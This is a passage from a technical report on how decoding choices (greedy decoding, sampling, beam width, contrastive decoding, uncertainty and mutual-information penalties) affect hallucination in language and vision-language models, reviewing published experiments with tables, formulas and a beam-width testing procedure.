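| Science | 49.3 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Education | 71.5 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| Open domain | 77.4 | 73.8 | 74.9 | 72.3 |

Greedy decoding was the best method in biomedicine and the worst in finance, education and the open domain. Li and colleagues concluded that beam search offers a good balance. ChatGPT showed a similar but weaker pattern. Top-p sampling lowered its hallucination rate in education from 53.4 to 47.2 per cent and made little difference in biomedicine, science or the open domain. These results concern answers drawn from training, where the most probable answer may be a common mistake, so a decoding setting that works for documents may not suit open questions, or the other way round.

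### Gains that come only from dropping sampling

If greedy decoding already beats sampling, a new method can look effective merely because it makes sampling greedier. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found this problem in research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a hallucination is typically a mention of an object that is not in the image.

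The usual test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". On three sets of these questions, the model LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 87.1, 85.8 and 83.6 per cent correctly with greedy decoding, and 83.6, 82.4 and 80.2 per cent with sampling. Qwen-VL's accuracy was 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding.

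For example, when asked whether a picture with no mobile phone in it contained one, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Greedy decoding always answers this question correctly, whereas sampling wrongly answers "yes" about once in eleven attempts.

Contrastive decoding is supposed to reduce such errors. In the version called visual contrastive decoding, the model processes the question *x* twice, once with the real image *v* and once with a distorted copy *v*′, and the procedure combines the two sets of logits:

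$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)$$

An answer that remains likely even when the image is unreadable presumably comes from language patterns, so the subtraction lowers its score. The subtraction can also promote absurd tokens, so the method adds a plausibility constraint that discards every token whose probability, given the real image, is less than a fraction β of the top token's. With β at 0.1, the threshold in the phone example would be 9.1 per cent, so the constraint would remove "yes" and leave only "no" to sample. Sampling would then give the same result as greedy decoding, even without the subtraction.

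Yin and colleagues tested this by applying the constraint to ordinary sampling without the contrast. Across three models and three sets of questions, full visual contrastive decoding improved on sampling by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the constraint alone by 1.2 to 1.6. They write that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain, but in their results its share ranges from about half to just over nine-tenths, depending on the model and the questions.

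Contrastive decoding also pushes the model towards answering "yes", even when greedy decoding is used both with and without it. On one set of questions, LLaVA had said "yes" too rarely, 39.2 per cent of the time. Contrastive decoding raised that to 46.4 per cent and accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. A crude rule that changed every close call to "yes" reached 89.6 per cent accuracy. On another set, where LLaVA already said "yes" too often, contrastive decoding cut accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

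A bias towards "yes" does not improve scores on image captioning. With greedy decoding, 21.6 per cent of LLaVA's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Adding visual contrastive decoding raised the figure to 25.4 per cent, higher than the 23.2 per cent for plain sampling.

A paper that claims to improve decoding should therefore include plain greedy decoding as a baseline. If it compares its method only with sampling, switching from sampling to greedy decoding may give some or all of the same gain. The experiment covered three contrastive methods that distort images or instructions, on vision-language models that are now old, so it doesn't rule out other uses of contrastive decoding.

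### Tests on newer models

Later comparisons mostly support greedy decoding as a starting point, though few measure hallucination in long texts. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA on three sets of questions about images and charts. In 24 of 27 comparisons, greedy decoding beat the best of six sampling methods by more than the variation between runs. On questions about charts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 83.1 per cent right with greedy decoding, 81.1 per cent with the best sampling method and 81.0 to 81.4 per cent with beam search.

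The errors that sampling introduced were rarely just rewordings. Among 177 chart questions that greedy decoding got right and top-k sampling got wrong, only 2.5 per cent of the wrong answers were equivalent in meaning to the correct answer, while 43.4 per cent were numbers that were off by more than 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when greedy decoding is bound to win. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives to an answer *a*, and *p*(*a*) the true probability that the answer is right. Write *a*¹ for the model's top answer and *a* for a sampled one. The calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between *q* and *p*, measured separately for the top answers and for the sampled ones. Swapping *p* for *q* can then mislead by no more than the two errors together:

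$$\mathbb{E}[p(a^1)-p(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q(a^1)-q(a)] - \text{ECE}_{\text{top}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{sampled}}$$

If the right-hand side is positive, greedy decoding gives more correct answers on average. This generalizes the ten-choice example. Greedy decoding does better when the model is clearly more confident in its first choice and that confidence is roughly justified. A user can estimate the terms from a small set of labelled questions. If the result is negative, the inequality doesn't show which method is better, and the user has to compare them in a test. In these experiments, sampling was clearly better only with LLaVA, whose confidence in its top answers was less reliable than Qwen's. The reasoning applies to short answers with one correct value, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it extends to long texts.

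Their direct test of hallucination used only 96 questions. Greedy decoding and beam search both had a hallucination rate of 34 per cent, and the sampling methods ranged from 35 to 43 per cent. With so few questions, even the widest of these gaps could be due to chance.

However, sampling sometimes does better. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the unmodified model answered 32.3 per cent of the questions in one benchmark correctly with sampling, 30.3 per cent with greedy decoding and 29.7 per cent with beam search. The sampling used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.7, which kept it close to greedy decoding.

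The largest recent test of question answering from a source document is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which ran 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding), 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, temperature 0 had the best overall accuracy in 54, but a higher temperature had the lowest rate of invented answers in 48. The paper concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

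The count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Three of the four temperatures tested were above zero, so if temperature had no effect, one of those three would produce the fewest inventions about 75 per cent of the time. That happened only 53 per cent of the time, so temperature zero produced the fewest inventions more often than chance would predict. Temperature also made little difference to overall accuracy on the shorter documents. The median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about two points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

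The same experiment found a more serious drawback of greedy decoding on long inputs. At 128,000 tokens and above, some models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, up to 48 times as often at temperature zero as at temperature 1. The problem was negligible at 32,000 tokens. Such an answer is useless even if it contains no invented facts, so a test of greedy decoding on long documents should count these failures separately.

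### Reasoning models

Loops are a particular problem for reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) explains that a model under greedy decoding can return to the same point in its reasoning and take the same wrong path, because the same continuation is again the most probable. Randomness helps the model leave the loop but does not correct the learning errors that caused it. To avoid such loops, developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

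A model can sample its reasoning and then switch to greedy decoding for the final answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Compared with using the same method throughout, switching raised accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of method and benchmark. Most gains were below one point, and the largest was 2.9 points. Switching requires no extra computation, but it is only possible where the decoding method can be changed partway through a response. It also cannot correct a mistake in the reasoning, because the answer depends on everything the model has already written.

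In the same experiment, beam search did surprisingly well on a benchmark of university-level questions, scoring 59.8 per cent against 54.1 per cent for greedy decoding and at most 54.6 per cent for the sampling methods. On the other two benchmarks, it matched or slightly beat the best of the other methods. These are accuracy scores for one small model, so they justify trying beam search on reasoning tasks but not yet preferring it in general.

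### Which settings are available

People who run an open-weight model themselves can use all three methods. Wan and colleagues used the generation code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which offers greedy decoding, sampling and beam search, and Chen and colleagues could still apply beam search to a recent reasoning model in 2026. For summaries and other outputs that follow closely from a source, greedy decoding is the sensible method to test first because it takes little computation and has no beam width to tune. Beam search is worth the extra computation if it does better on the user's own documents.

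Commercial interfaces offer fewer decoding options. Li and colleagues had to leave beam search out of their ChatGPT experiments because the interface did not support it. Temperature control is more widely available, but OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 accepted only the default value. In mid-2026, *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of code that builds three-dimensional objects, ran three Gemini 3 models through Google's interface at temperatures from 0 to 2. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 did not measurably affect the quality of the code from the two stronger models, Pro and Flash. At temperature 0, the weakest model, Flash Lite, produced far more reasoning, about 63,000 tokens per task when the instructions were in text.

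A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs. In the Gemini test, the final outputs were nearly the same each time but the reasoning behind them varied, so a comparison still needs several outputs per input.

Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, which are useful even when the user cannot change the search. In the Harwick summary, they would show "town" at 0.5 and "outdoor" at 0.4, and so close a gap marks the word as one to check against the source. Providers change these controls between models, so users should check the documentation for the exact version they plan to run.

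## Setting the beam width, and when a wider search adds hallucinations

The experiments in the previous section used beam widths of 3, 5 and 10. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a width of 2 to 5 is usually enough. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that doubling the width nearly doubled the running time.

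A wider beam takes more compute and usually finds a text with a higher probability under the model. In machine translation, quality typically rises with the first few increases in width and then falls. Researchers call this decline the beam search curse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows an English–German system whose quality peaked at a width of 10, after which its translations became too short. The decline matters for hallucination because two separate mechanisms can make a more probable text less faithful.

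### Why a guess outscores an omission

One XSum article reports that Graham, a 29-year-old Scottish footballer, has signed a two-year contract with a club in Gloucestershire. It gives neither his first name nor his position. The reference summary calls him "Hibernian striker Brian Graham", while BART's summary has "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season". The first name and position in BART's summary are unsupported by the article, and the loan contradicts it.

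In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) use this example to explain why a search for the most probable summary produces guesses. They sampled 43 summaries of player signings. All gave the player's full name and 88 per cent gave his position, often without support in the article. A model trained on such summaries learns that the position is rarely missing.

Write *F* for the detail in question, and count "no mention" as one of its possible values. King and colleagues assume that a more probable value of *F* always yields a more probable complete summary. The mode then contains the value

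$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{f} P(F = f \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "no mention" a probability of 0.12, in line with the sample, and the rest is split, using invented figures, between "midfielder" (0.35), "defender" (0.23), "striker" (0.20) and "goalkeeper" (0.10). "Midfielder" is the most likely option, with almost three times the probability of "no mention". But by the model's own probabilities, only 40 per cent of summaries that name a position should say "midfielder", so that guess is more likely wrong than right. Omission would be the most likely option only if every position were below 0.12, which would take at least eight positions of similar probability.

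Two observations support the argument. In BART's summaries of signings, the common positions were even more dominant than in the training data, as one would expect if the model falls back on them when the article doesn't help. King and colleagues also made up a short report of a fatal fire and varied the building and place name to get nine versions. All nine of BART's summaries hallucinated the location, and eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital, which the report did not. But BART sometimes chose a rare position, so misleading associations between words in the article and details in the summary probably contribute too.

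This mechanism does not need a wide beam. "Midfielder" is usually the most probable word at its own step, so greedy decoding makes the same guess. The argument implies that a more thorough search will not remove such guesses. This is consistent with the XSum ratings in the previous section, where beam search was no more faithful than greedy decoding.

### How an unrelated sentence overtakes a faithful one

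Widening the beam directly harms the output when the model gives a low probability to the start of an unfaithful text but high probabilities to the tokens that follow. Suppose a faithful translation starts with a token of probability 0.30, and an unrelated sentence starts with one of probability 0.02. Each later token has a probability of 0.5 in the faithful translation and 0.6 in the unrelated sentence, perhaps because the unrelated sentence is a stock phrase that appeared often in the training data.

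| Further tokens | Faithful text | Unrelated text | Ratio, faithful to unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.0094 | 0.0016 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.00029 | 0.00012 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 0.0000183 | 0.0000157 | 1.17 |
| 15 | 0.0000092 | 0.0000094 | 0.97 |

The unrelated text is fifteen times less probable at the start, but its probability relative to the other text grows by a factor of 1.2 with every token, so it becomes the more probable of the two after 15 more tokens. A length penalty makes no difference because the two texts are equally long.

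The unrelated text can win only if the beam has kept it until then. After the second token, its probability is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. Any continuation of the faithful opening with a probability above 0.04 ranks higher, and there can be up to 13 of these. A beam of width 4 may therefore fill up with variants of the faithful translation and drop the unrelated text at this step, while a beam of width 50 probably has room to keep it.

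Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found this pattern in a German–English translation model trained on medical texts. They tested it on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles, comparing the probabilities of the correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentences had about the same probability per token. On medical input the initial gap was much larger, so an unrelated sentence was less likely to stay in the beam.

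In one output, for example, a line from the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which reads like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

### What happened at widths 1, 4 and 50

Wang and Sennrich had two native German speakers rate the translations. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. This definition is narrower than the one used in this report because it excludes translations with only a single invented detail. The raters judged 500 translations per system at width 4 and 200 each at widths 1 and 50.

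The next table shows the share of hallucinations on the four unfamiliar kinds of text. The figures in brackets are BLEU scores, which rate a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Label smoothing is a training technique that assigns a little probability to tokens other than the correct one.

| Training | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
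| Standard | 28% (8.9) | 35% (9.7) | 37% (9.3) |
| Standard, then minimum risk training | 24% (9.1) | 29% (10.2) | 33% (9.9) |
| With label smoothing | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| With label smoothing, then minimum risk training | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

In all four systems, hallucinations increased at each step. For the standard system with label smoothing, the rise from 27 to 39 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Treating the samples as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 12 points plus or minus 9. Taken alone, the rise from 27 to 33 per cent could be due to chance, though hallucinations also rose in the other three systems.

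BLEU improved between widths 1 and 4 in every system, while the hallucination rate rose. Someone who tuned the width by BLEU would have chosen 4 and increased hallucinations without noticing.

The kind of text also affected the hallucination rate much more than the beam width did. On medical input, the rate was only 1 to 2 per cent at the standard width. Even greedy decoding hallucinated on more than a quarter of the unfamiliar sentences, so a narrow beam does not prevent hallucination on input that the model cannot handle.

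### Training on the model's own output

In standard training, the model learns to predict each token of a reference translation, given the correct tokens before it. It is not trained to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when it translates, and this mismatch is known as exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias makes the model rely too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source.

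Minimum risk training removes the mismatch. For each training sentence, Wang and Sennrich sampled four translations from the model, scored them with a version of BLEU, and shifted probability towards the better ones. Afterwards the gap in probability between correct translations and random sentences was wider at later tokens too, so an unrelated sentence was penalised throughout its length. Hallucinations fell by a relative 11 to 21 per cent. They still increased with beam width, but for the system with label smoothing the relative increase from width 1 to width 50 was 33 per cent instead of 44.

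Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found a matching result for translation quality. On an unfamiliar kind of text, widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered their original model's score by 0.25 BLEU points, but did not lower the same model's score after minimum risk training. They did not measure hallucination. Many current chat models also learn from their own outputs through reinforcement learning, which may make them less prone to this fault, but neither experiment tested such models.

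### Is the model at fault, or the aim?

Researchers disagree about what the beam search curse reveals. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, blame the model. They devised a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. Since each added token lowers the total log-probability, the search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its total falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. The search is too slow for ordinary use, but they ran it on 2,169 sentences in an English-to-German experiment.

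| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. If every token of a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00004. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker, so it is more probable even if that marker has a probability of just 0.0001. Beam search misses the empty translation because many ordinary first words are more probable than the end marker at the first step. They conclude that translation systems work only because of "just the right amount of beam search errors", and that the model fails to represent whether a translation covers its source.

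Dividing the score by the length only partly fixes the problem. On the roughly half of the sentences where this test was possible, the correction raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU points, but beam search reached 37.0 without it. The model can also rank non-empty texts badly. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence, with the empty text first and the best translation tenth.

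Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the problem lies in searching for the mode, the single most probable translation. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from the model and found that the probability was spread over a huge number of texts. For Nepali and Sinhala, on text unlike the training data, the beam search output was among the 1,000 samples for only 5 to 8 per cent of sentences. The empty text, where it appeared at all, appeared about once in 1,000 samples. The samples also resembled human translations in length and vocabulary more closely than the beam search outputs did. On this view, the model has learned translation reasonably well, but its most probable text is a poor guide to what it has learned.

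Random sampling still produced worse translations than beam search by METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. Averaged over six translation directions on the same test texts, single samples scored 22.4 and beam search scored 28.6. Eikema and Aziz instead recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the other candidates. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), they found that this method is free of the beam search curse.

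Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, take a third position: even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which a small share ε of the abstracts has been replaced by one of ten bad texts. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10. The bad texts are more probable as soon as

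$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon > 7.9\times 10^{-30}$$

No amount of data cleaning could get below that. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, a bad text becomes the mode only if bad texts make up more than a third of the data. The mode is therefore safest where few answers are acceptable.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on large language models, using 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of them with LLaMA-7B, which had no training in following instructions. It was empty for 16 per cent with Alpaca and 7.7 per cent with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to respond to users. The instructions that still produced an empty mode were generally more open-ended. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, it often repeated the prompt.

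These results show that the problem lies partly in the model and partly in the aim of finding its most probable output, the mode. Fine-tuning made empty modes much rarer, and in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment a larger translation model had half as many as the smaller one. The unrelated sentences in Wang and Sennrich's experiment are also a fault of the model, because the model itself gave them such high probabilities. But the noise argument shows that better models will not make the mode trustworthy for long, open-ended texts. A user who cannot retrain the model can only stop aiming for the mode, either by keeping the beam narrow or by choosing among its candidates with a different score.

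Counting only hallucinations would miss cases where the most probable output is empty. Exact search might even look like an improvement by that count, although 51.8 per cent of its translations are empty.

### Tests of width on large language models

Newer experiments confirm that a wide beam can hurt large language models, though most measure something other than hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) prompted Command R in English to answer in other languages. The share of answers with every line in the requested language fell from 74.1 per cent with greedy decoding to 70.3 per cent at width 5 and 68.4 per cent at width 10. For non-Indo-European languages, it fell from 73.9 to 65.6 per cent.

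Stray foreign words inside otherwise correct answers became slightly rarer over the same range. The difference probably has the same explanation as the unrelated sentence above. A better search avoids a single English word in a Korean answer because that word is an improbable token, but it can find an answer wholly in English, which is consistent and has probable tokens throughout. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports the same weakness in older multilingual translation systems, where wider beams produced more output in the wrong language, some of it little more than a copy of the source.

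*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why widening the beam can make results worse. The researchers applied beam search to whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions in fields such as mathematics and medicine. One version scored each step by perplexity, a measure of how probable the text is under the model. The other used a process reward model, trained separately to judge whether a step is correct.

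| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With the same models and the same search, widening helped under one score and did nothing or did harm under the other. The explanation is a form of the winner's curse. Every score is partly noise, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to belong to a candidate that got lucky. The more wrong candidates there are, the luckier the luckiest of them will be. If the right candidate is better than the wrong ones by Δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, Dalal and colleagues estimate that the search can safely compare up to

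$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. When Δ equals σ, that is between two and three candidates. When Δ is 2.33 times σ, it is 16, which corresponds to a width of 4 in their set-up. A modest improvement in the score therefore allows a much wider search. The estimate is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that only one candidate is right.

The experiment measured correct answers, not faithfulness, and the drop for Llama is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.4 points at width 4. But a similar contrast appears in summarization. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) found that widening the beam from 4 to 12 raised most automatic faithfulness scores for both Llama 3 8B and BART when a separate selector picked sentences from the beam's candidates.

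No single width suits every task. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, translated English into 124 languages with the model NLLB-200 at widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. About half of the languages benefited from a width of 7, and the others did best with a narrower beam. They measured overlap with reference translations, which can improve while hallucinations increase, as the German–English results showed. For open-ended writing, *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that greedy decoding and beam search both produced a good deal of repetition, though models fine-tuned as assistants repeated themselves much less with greedy decoding.

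None of these experiments counted unsupported content at several beam widths while selecting the output by probability alone. The most direct evidence is still the 2020 German–English experiment, which used a small model on text far from its training data. Users of a current model therefore have to test for themselves how beam width affects hallucination.

### A procedure for sweeping the width

The test protocol described earlier also works for comparing widths, with a few additions.

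1. Run a pilot with widths 1 and 2 on a small set of documents, as Dalal and colleagues recommend. If width 2 changes few outputs and improves none of them, stay with greedy decoding.
2. Otherwise, generate outputs at widths 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the running time is proportional to the width, the four runs together take about 15 times as long as greedy decoding alone. Add a width of 32 or 50 on a small subset, only to see how the system fails when it searches too hard.
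3. Retune the length penalty at every width. Stahlberg and Byrne warn that such corrections often work only for the width at which someone tuned them.
4. Besides the length and copying figures that the protocol already calls for, save each output's log-probability, its language, and the gap between its score and that of the runner-up.
5. Have people rate the outputs that differ between widths. An average over familiar and unfamiliar documents could hide a rise like the one from 27 to 39 per cent.
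6. Choose the narrowest width that the ratings cannot distinguish from the best one, and confirm it on fresh documents. The best of four widths on one sample has probably had some luck, for the same reason that the best of many noisy candidates has.

A small gap between the two best scores is a warning sign that needs no human ratings. Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections that Mistral had made by perplexity in biology questions, and in 44 per cent of them the two best candidates were less than 0.1 apart. In one case a wrong path beat the right one by 0.009. With gaps this small, the search is choosing almost at random. The threshold depends on which score is used, so 0.1 is not a general rule.

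When a wide beam gives a worse text than a narrow one, the saved log-probabilities help to locate the fault. If the worse text has the higher log-probability, the search worked correctly and the fault is in the score, so widening the beam further will not help. If the worse text has the lower log-probability, the wide beam discarded the better text during the search. Both texts should be scored with the same length penalty.

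Over-search tends to show up in four ways.

| Sign | What to look for as the width grows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Short output | average length falls, or some outputs are empty | every extra token lowers the score |
| Generic output | the same details and phrases recur for different documents | the commonest guess is more probable than an omission |
| Copied output | the share of copied sequences jumps, or a translation stays in the source language | copies in the training data |
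| Unrelated output | names and numbers from the source are missing from a fluent text | an improbable opening with a probable continuation |

A small flaw in the training data can cause frequent copying. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced some translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10 per cent of the training examples were copies, about 50 per cent of beam search outputs were copies too, at a beam width of only 5.

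Output unrelated to the source often has a recognizable pattern of token probabilities. Eikema and Aziz cite a finding by Cohen and Beck that translations from wide beams often begin with unlikely tokens and continue with almost certain ones. For example, if an output's first token has a probability of 0.02 and its later tokens are all highly probable, the output is worth checking against the source.

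A better length penalty may be enough to fix output that is too short, while output unrelated to the source calls for a narrower beam. Generic guesses such as "midfielder" are harder to remove, because greedy decoding makes them too. Removing them requires a penalty or a ban on words that the source does not support.

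## Penalising or blocking unsupported words during the search

A decoder has to identify unsupported words before it can penalise or ban them. No list of these words comes with the source, so the methods in this section use indirect signs. Some measure how uncertain the model is, and others measure how much the source raises a word's probability. PINOCCHIO, the strictest of these methods, also checks whether the source contains something similar to the word. All of these signs can be computed at every step of the search, but they sometimes flag the wrong word.

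### Penalising uncertainty

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, subtract a measure of uncertainty *u* from the usual beam search score, with a weight λ that sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

Their basic measure is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability over more tokens:

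$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy cannot be close to zero if unsuitable tokens hold much of the probability. But entropy is also high when there are many good ways to continue, and penalising those positions does not help. Xiao and Wang therefore train five models and split the entropy of the models' averaged prediction into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic part is the remainder, which reflects disagreement between the models.

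If three models each give three possible tokens a probability of one third, the entropy of their averaged prediction is 1.10, and all of it is aleatoric because the models make the same prediction. If each model instead gives a different token a probability of 0.98, the averaged prediction has the same entropy, but 0.99 of the 1.10 is epistemic.

The next table shows what the two penalties did to captions from one image-captioning model.

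| Penalty | Weight λ | Hallucinated objects | Objects mentioned | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5% | 7,328 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 4.9% | 7,078 | 0.2% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 3.6% | 6,493 | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric | 1 | 4.7% | 6,800 | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric | 4 | 4.1% | 4,349 | 28.4% |

The epistemic penalty does better, but it also removes real objects from the captions. If the hallucination rates are shares of the objects mentioned, the weight of 80 removed about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 real ones. A heavy aleatoric penalty turned more than a quarter of the captions into stock phrases, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

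People also rated 100 descriptions of Wikipedia tables at each of three epistemic weights. The share of faithful descriptions was 79 per cent without a penalty, 84 per cent at a weight of 10 and 80 per cent at 20. Fluency fell from 92 to 83 to 73 per cent across the same weights. With samples of this size, the five-point gain in faithfulness could easily be due to chance.

One reason for the weak effect is that entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the word chosen there. In the Harwick example, "town" and "outdoor" are candidates for the same position, so both incur the same penalty (entropy 0.94). After "outdoor", the model gives most of the probability to "pool" (entropy 0.33), while after "town" it spreads the probability across "pool", "baths" and "hall" (0.97). A penalty on total entropy would therefore widen the lead of the hallucinated "outdoor" sentence. Xiao and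 Wang acknowledge the general problem and add that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

Uncertainty is more useful as a warning than as a penalty. In the same table-description task, raters judged 99 per cent of the outputs with the lowest average uncertainty to be faithful, compared with 41 per cent of those with the highest. Someone could use these uncertainty scores to decide which outputs to check by hand, whatever the decoding method. The penalty depends on beam search, and *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) notes that it does not carry over to methods such as top-k sampling.

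### Subtracting the probability without the source

The mutual-information score of van der Poel and colleagues does distinguish between words at the same position. It builds on their suggestion that an unsure model falls back on words that were frequent in training. A second language model, which never sees the source, estimates how likely each word is anyway. When the summarization model's entropy reaches a threshold τ, the score subtracts a share λ of that log-probability:

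$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\}\,\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the sequence of tokens already written, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When λ = 1, the difference is the pointwise mutual information between the source and the token, which measures how much more likely the source makes the token.

In the earlier example, the article about the footballer Graham doesn't give his first name. Suppose the model is choosing between "Scott" and "the player", counted here as one token. The probabilities are invented.

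| Candidate | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Plain log-probability | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.131 | Score at λ = 0.066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | 0.30 | 0.25 | −1.20 | −0.51 | −1.02 | −1.11 |
| the player | 0.12 | 0.02 | −2.12 | −0.16 | −1.61 | −1.86 |

The source barely changes the probability of "Scott" but makes "the player" six times as likely. At λ = 0.5, the supported wording, "the player", moves above "Scott" in the ranking.

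The last two columns use the weights that van der Poel and colleagues chose, 0.131 for a Transformer trained from scratch and 0.066 for BART, with entropy thresholds of about 3.6. "Scott" still ranks first at both weights, because with these probabilities the ranking changes only above 0.36. (The paper's appendix gives BART's weight as 0.656, apparently a misprint. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reuses the published settings and gives 0.0656.) The entropy at "town" and "outdoor" is 0.94, far below the threshold of about 3.6, so the score would have no effect there.

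The tuning procedure probably kept the weights low because it maximised a score in which ROUGE counted about three times as much as the reduction in the probability of hallucinated tokens. ROUGE favours summaries that resemble XSum's references, which often contain hallucinations themselves.

With such small weights, the results hardly change. On BART, ROUGE-L stayed at 37.2, one automatic faithfulness score rose from 12.6 to 12.8, and FactCC fell from 23.2 to 22.7. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FactCC less because the other faithfulness score's detector was trained on XSum, but they had no human ratings. When Chae and colleagues reran the method, it scored 60.09 on AlignScore, another automatic measure of faithfulness, compared with 60.02 for ordinary beam search.

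A source can also make a word more likely without supporting it. For example, a report of a fire makes "arrested" more likely even if it mentions no arrest. Chae and colleagues address this problem by giving the second model a hint of the topic, made up of three keywords from the article and the phrase "that is to say". The score then subtracts how likely a word is for any article of that kind. For an article that predicted a successful 2017 for Scottish businesses, the earlier score produced a summary about a "warning" over the economy, while the topic-aware score produced one about an expected successful year.

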